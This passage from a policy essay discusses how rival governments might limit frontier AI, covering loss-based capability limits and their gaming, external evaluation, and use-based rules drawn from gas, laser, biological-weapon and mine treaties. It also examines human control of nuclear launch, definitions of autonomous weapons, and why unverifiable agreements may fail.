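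In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers agree on common limits based on measurements of their models, and not cross each limit until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One of these measurements is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which Pachocki argues developers should use to compare models. The usual measure is loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 means that the model typically gave the correct piece of text a probability of about one half.

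Loss is a single number that developers already record, and it follows ability more closely than compute does because it reflects better methods as well as more chips. But it covers only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A change in how OpenAI's models split up text may have distorted the comparison, but an agency using that scale would hardly have rated GPT-5.2 as stronger. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 is about twice as good as Claude Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index.

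Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica summarises two of Anthropic's worries, which are that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could spend the time finding better ways to train.

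Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence of how much ability could grow in that way. At a fixed loss, the capability scores of openly released reasoning models rose about half as fast as the best scores overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. A cap on loss might therefore halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and companies under a cap would have more reason to improve the later stages.

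Comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing one company's models, because developers divide text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 14. If one divides the passage into 14 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit.

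In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test texts. They worry more about manipulation. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was a subtler version of it or a real improvement. They also note that Pachocki's proposal does not name anyone to decide such cases, but they still support the proposal as a first standard that others could amend.

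Anthropic decides for itself which of its models trigger its 14-day wait. In September, Karpf (2026) questioned this kind of arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A government agency would have less to gain from how a model was classified. But in an agreement between the United States and China, each country's agency would be judging its own companies, and would have a reason to prefer a scale that made their newest model look ordinary.

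Outsiders with good access do not always get a clear answer either. METR, an independent research group, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Chinese inspectors would need to see at least as much as METR did, including evidence that an American company was unwilling to let its rivals read.

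### Joint testing and wider margins

People who favour agreements based on capability reply that the tests can improve if more parties take part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an independent group. Amodei wants the law to place outside evaluators inside every leading company, with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such evaluators track, among other things, how much AI research AI does itself. Evaluators who can read training records and try their own ways of drawing out an ability are much harder to fool than outsiders who can only ask a list of questions.

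All these testers work with the developer's permission, and none represents a rival state. Rival states could start with something like the 1988 nuclear experiment, in which American and Soviet teams measured the same explosions. American and Chinese testers could separately examine the same openly released model and then compare their scores. Both sides would learn how far two competent teams can disagree, and neither would have to give away a secret. They would still not know what each other's secret models could do.

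The other reply is to leave a margin. Scher and colleagues argue for a conservative limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They are discussing compute, but the same reasoning applies to an ability test that may give too low a score. Scores on the Remote Labor Index give a rough idea of how large the margin must be. If they can rise by 20 points from one leading model to the next, a 10-point margin is too small. Inspectors could use a smaller margin if they tested models at intervals during training, which would also let them stop a run before it finished.

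A wide margin makes an agreement safer but harder to accept, because companies and armed forces most want to use the models just below the danger. Governments would have to give up abilities they value to guard against a danger that no test has yet found. Lifland expects contested judgements of this kind under any rules, given the state of the science. Lifland would still let the government block a model, arguing that companies are worse placed to weigh the risks to everyone else.

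## Can an agreement be drawn around what AI is used for?

Governments could also restrict how people use AI systems without limiting the systems' abilities. A use line, meaning a limit based on the purpose or setting in which people use AI, does not require measuring training compute or testing for hidden abilities. It would also leave most civilian AI unrestricted.

Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI would be as impractical as a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. But governments of that era made rules about particular industrial products, such as gas shells and expanding bullets. Some of those rules lasted, and others collapsed within months of a war starting.

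### Gas, lasers and germs

The Hague Declaration of 1899 forbade projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In October 1914 the German army fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that held shrapnel as well as an irritant powder, so Germany could say that spreading gas was not their sole object. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres, German troops used no projectiles to spread chlorine. They opened thousands of cylinders of it and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. Lamberth and Scharre consider the attack technically allowable under the declaration, although a separate Hague rule against poison arguably covered it.

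Better drafting might not have prevented the attack. Lamberth and Scharre point out that nobody knew beforehand how useful gas would be, and that Germany was looking for a weapon that could win the war. A government in that position would probably have found another excuse or attacked without one.

A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a second combat function does not exempt a laser from the ban. The protocol sets no limit on a laser's power, so its drafters did not have to predict how the technology would develop. It does not cover a rangefinder that happens to blind a soldier.

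The ban on lasers that permanently blind people has held so far. CNAS attributes this partly to the ban's narrow scope, because armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. An army can therefore still legally stop an enemy soldier from aiming. The ban's success is weaker evidence that armies would keep to a ban on something they had no substitute for.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it bans by purpose, because laboratories need dangerous microbes to make vaccines. It forbids types and quantities of biological agents "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A flask of anthrax may be legal or illegal depending on why its owner grew it. The convention has no inspectors, only a small support office in Geneva. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected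 the draft in 2001.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the convention's official copies, expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing, partly under cover of a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause for years. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

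Armies that use gas or blinding lasers in battle leave injured people as evidence, but a government that secretly prepares biological weapons may leave no evidence until something goes wrong. The purpose of an AI system can be just as hard to detect, depending on where the system is.

### Human control over nuclear launch

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that this was the first time the two countries had made this statement. China's official summary included a similar statement, the newspaper Dawn reported.

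The line is easy to state because it is a total ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons. The leaders did not have to choose a numerical limit or define AI. They also had little to give up, since neither government had said it wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war.

Other commitments draw the line in different places. Britain and France promise human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their nuclear decisions. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 used similar language, so the United States had already promised more on its own than it later agreed with China. The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) went further, calling for human control and oversight of whole nuclear command systems.

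| Statement | What people must control |
|---|---|
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |

Suppose a program identifies a satellite signal as an incoming missile, estimates that it will land in ten minutes and recommends a response. If a president then gives the order, a person has made the decision, as the 2024 statement requires. But the president has seen only what the program selected. Under the British and French wording, a person would also have to be involved in assessing the signal.

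*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes two risks of using AI in nuclear decisions. Engineers have little data from real nuclear emergencies to train or test a program on, so a program that does well in simulations may still raise false alarms. Officers under pressure may also trust a program's recommendation too much because it seems more objective than a colleague's opinion.

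The armed forces already use AI in this advisory role. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret large amounts of data. This use is compatible with the 2024 statement, which does not mention analysis.

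### How the nuclear powers voted

The General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Four of these governments had already endorsed human control in some form, so the vote looks inconsistent. According to RSIS, Britain, France and the United States complained that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in command systems, and China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. These objections concern the resolution's breadth and where the subject should be discussed. They suggest that the nuclear powers will resist a rule that covers more than the final decision, but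 they don't mean that any of the nine wants automatic launch.

The United States has also become warier of UN action on military AI generally. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US opposed a milder resolution that autumn after voting for a similar one in 2024. Its delegation feared a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

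Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on American television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

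Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it extends beyond nuclear weapons. It may also be weaker, since an officer who only passes on a computer's order is "involved" in a decision without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

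### Why outsiders can't check a command system

Satellite photographs of a missile silo can't show whether a person or a program will send the launch order. The software runs on closed networks, often underground, and the order would look the same to an outsider either way. Lamberth and Scharre accept that a rival probably could not observe compliance with a limit on AI in nuclear command.

An early example is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 that could send launch orders to the remaining missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. Former Soviet officers say that planners considered a fully automatic version but chose to leave the last decision to a small crew in a bunker. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in 1993. Foreigners still rely largely on those officers' word about the crew's role, because a fully automatic version could have used the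 same bunkers, radios and rockets.

Inspectors inside the bunker would not solve the problem. If the difference between a legal system and an illegal one lies in its software, the owner can install a new version when the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest two possible remedies, neither of which is ready:

- A device could monitor the software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. But a routine update on the eve of a war might then look like preparation for a breach.
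- Engineers could fix the permitted program permanently in a chip. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had no other route for a launch order.

To confirm that, they would need to trace how an order travels from the president to the missiles, and anyone who knew the route would know where to cut it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is more severe here than in a data centre, because a government that lets a rival learn how to disable its command system may lose its ability to retaliate.

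### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. UN guidance quoted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) defines such weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The US Defense Department similarly defines them as any weapons that can select and engage targets once someone has activated them.

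In 2018 China proposed a much narrower definition of autonomous weapons than the American one. A weapon would count only if, among other things, people had no control over it throughout its task and could not stop it. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles is autonomous under the American definition, but not under the Chinese one if people can stop it. China said the same year that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but under its own definition the ban would restrict almost nothing that an army is likely to want.

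Many supporters of a treaty ask for "meaningful human control", which avoids disputes about the machine but requires judging whether a person was really in control. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the border of Iraq and Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both of its crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an enemy missile. The operators made the decision to fire, but they had only about a minute to make it, and few people would consider that a good example of human control.

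The same weapon can also run under human control or automatically. Patriot crews can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically, which they may need to do if many missiles arrive at once. A pilot might watch through a small attack drone's camera and choose a target. If jamming cuts the radio link, software can steer the drone for the last few hundred metres, and additional software could choose the target. The camera and chip would be the same in each case, and a witness would film the same final dive. The drone's records might show whether a person or software chose the target, but the drone's owner holds those records.

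A commander can therefore change a legal weapon into an illegal one by changing a setting, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Militaries also need autonomous drones most when jamming has made human control impossible. Where place-based treaties lasted, governments usually had another way to meet their military needs, but a remotely piloted drone is a good substitute for an autonomous one only while the radio works.

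### Two more years of talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the laser protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a legally binding treaty by 2026.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, cited by Jurist, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

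The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called this a "significant step forward". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, complains that states have settled for a fourteenth year of talking about these weapons. The ambassador has a point, because the experts now have a text to write, but no state is committed to anything yet because the text's legal status is undecided.

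Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one in a separate forum without the states that object, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's warning that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Such a treaty might still make these weapons less respectable, but it would do little to reassure an army facing Russian drones.

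### Regulating what a machine looks like

Because outsiders can't see a machine's software, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments could instead regulate features that outsiders can see and owners can't easily change, such as size, weight, endurance or payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, including those with a human pilot. Some Cold War treaties likewise banned or limited whole classes of missile, because inspectors would have struggled to tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.

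Banning armed drones below a size limit would make a breach much easier to see. An inspector who found one would not need to read its code, and an overnight software update could not make it legal again.

A ban on small armed drones would forbid far more than the use that worries people, which is drones choosing their own targets. Small armed drones are now one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. Both armies use them in enormous numbers, and nearly all have human pilots. Ukraine said it made more than two million drones in 2024. A government that depends on these weapons for its survival would not give them up to prevent future versions from choosing targets. Soldiers can also turn a shop-bought camera drone into a weapon by attaching a grenade, so even a complete ban on military production would leave plenty of drones available.

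Size is also a poor guide to autonomy. A ban on small drones would not cover a large aircraft or an uncrewed ship with the same software. The proposal should work better for weapons that are big, expensive and still rare, because fewer governments rely on them and factories can't produce thousands unnoticed. Lamberth and Scharre similarly argue that weapons bans are sometimes easier to agree on before armies depend on the weapon.

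They also suggest rules for how a machine behaves. Uncrewed warships could be required to keep a certain distance from other ships, for example, or to give a recognisable warning before using force. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea is a precedent. Any crew nearby could see whether a ship followed these rules, whatever program was steering it. But a ship that followed them in peacetime might not do so in a war, because its owner could change the program in between.

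### Where an autonomous weapon may operate

A treaty could also allow autonomous weapons in some places and forbid them in others. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for limits on the area and the length of time in which they may operate. It would also confine them to situations with no civilians present.

Governments have regulated the use of a much simpler autonomous weapon, the mine. A Hague convention of 1907 required drifting sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A 1996 protocol requires armies to keep long-lasting anti-personnel mines inside fenced, marked and guarded areas. Sailors can avoid a minefield if the navy has announced its position, and anyone can see whether a minefield on land is fenced.

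A geographic limit on autonomous drones would make it easy to judge whether a strike took place in a permitted area, but not whether the drone was acting autonomously. Because drones move, the boundary would normally be a list of coordinates in their software. Suppose a treaty allowed autonomous drones only within 10 kilometres of a front line, and one hit a truck 25 kilometres behind it. Everybody could see where the strike took place, but the owner could say that a pilot had chosen the truck, which the treaty would allow, and only the drone's records could show otherwise.

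A limit on endurance would depend less on trust. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour on a 20-minute battery can't travel more than 20 kilometres, whatever its software does. Inspectors could measure the battery, but a soldier could fit a bigger one or launch the drone from closer to the target.

Battlefields are also hard to use as boundaries, because front lines move and armies fight in towns. The Hague rules of 1907 banned the bombardment of "undefended" cities. Lamberth and Scharre say the ban failed because its drafters did not foresee how weak air defences would be against bombers. A ban on autonomous weapons in cities would be easy to state, but somebody would have to decide where a city ends and whether it still counts as one once the civilians have fled.

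The boundary would be clearer if the zone excluded every armed uncrewed machine, because an observer would only have to see one there to identify a violation. Two governments might accept this in peacetime for a strip of border or the water around a naval base, where neither wants an accidental clash. It would be an ordinary place-based limit with most of the advantages of the Cold War ones, but it would leave autonomous weapons unrestricted everywhere else.

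### Can a rule last if nobody can check it?

Some people think a shared interest is enough to sustain an agreement without inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre find that an agreement's legal status seems to matter much less to its success than the fear of retaliation in kind. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint in deploying neutron bombs without a formal agreement. The ban on blinding laser weapons also has no inspectors.

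Fear of a response in kind, though, only deters breaches that the other side can detect. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 ban on gas would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it. This threat was credible because soldiers notice a gas attack. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. If a state secretly changed its command system, other states would not know to respond.

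Coe and Vaynman's model of cheating, adapted slightly, shows what is left. In their version a cheat whose secret work succeeds loses the rewards of the agreement. If nobody ever learns of the success, the cheat loses nothing, and the condition for a stable agreement shrinks to:

G ≤ k / λ

As before, G is the cheat's gain, k is the cost of a round of secret work, and λ is its chance of success. With the invented values used earlier (k = 1 and λ = 0.1), the agreement holds only if the system is worth 10 or less. The size of the reward for complying no longer matters, because the cheat collects it anyway.

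Automatic nuclear launch may well meet that condition, because it could do its owner more harm than good. A false alarm would trigger a launch and bring retaliation on the country whose computer made the mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a malfunction. Such cases give any government a reason to keep a person in charge of launches, even if it thinks its rival is cheating.

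That reason could weaken. The Soviet planners who considered an automatic Perimeter feared that an American strike would kill the leadership before anyone could respond. If faster missiles or better targeting revive that fear, a government may decide that letting a computer order a launch is less dangerous than risking such a strike. The broader promise to keep people involved in informing the decision is weaker still, because AI that analyses warnings faster is useful every day.

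Autonomous weapons are less likely to meet the condition. An army that switches its weapons to autonomous mode when its radios fail gains an immediate advantage, and a mistake usually does it far less harm than a nuclear war would. Commanders have some reason for restraint, since a drone that picks its own targets may hit their troops. That risk should encourage them to test the weapons carefully, but it gives them little reason to renounce the weapons altogether.

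A rule that cannot be verified can also increase the suspicion it is meant to reduce. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969 but had no inspection record to prove it.
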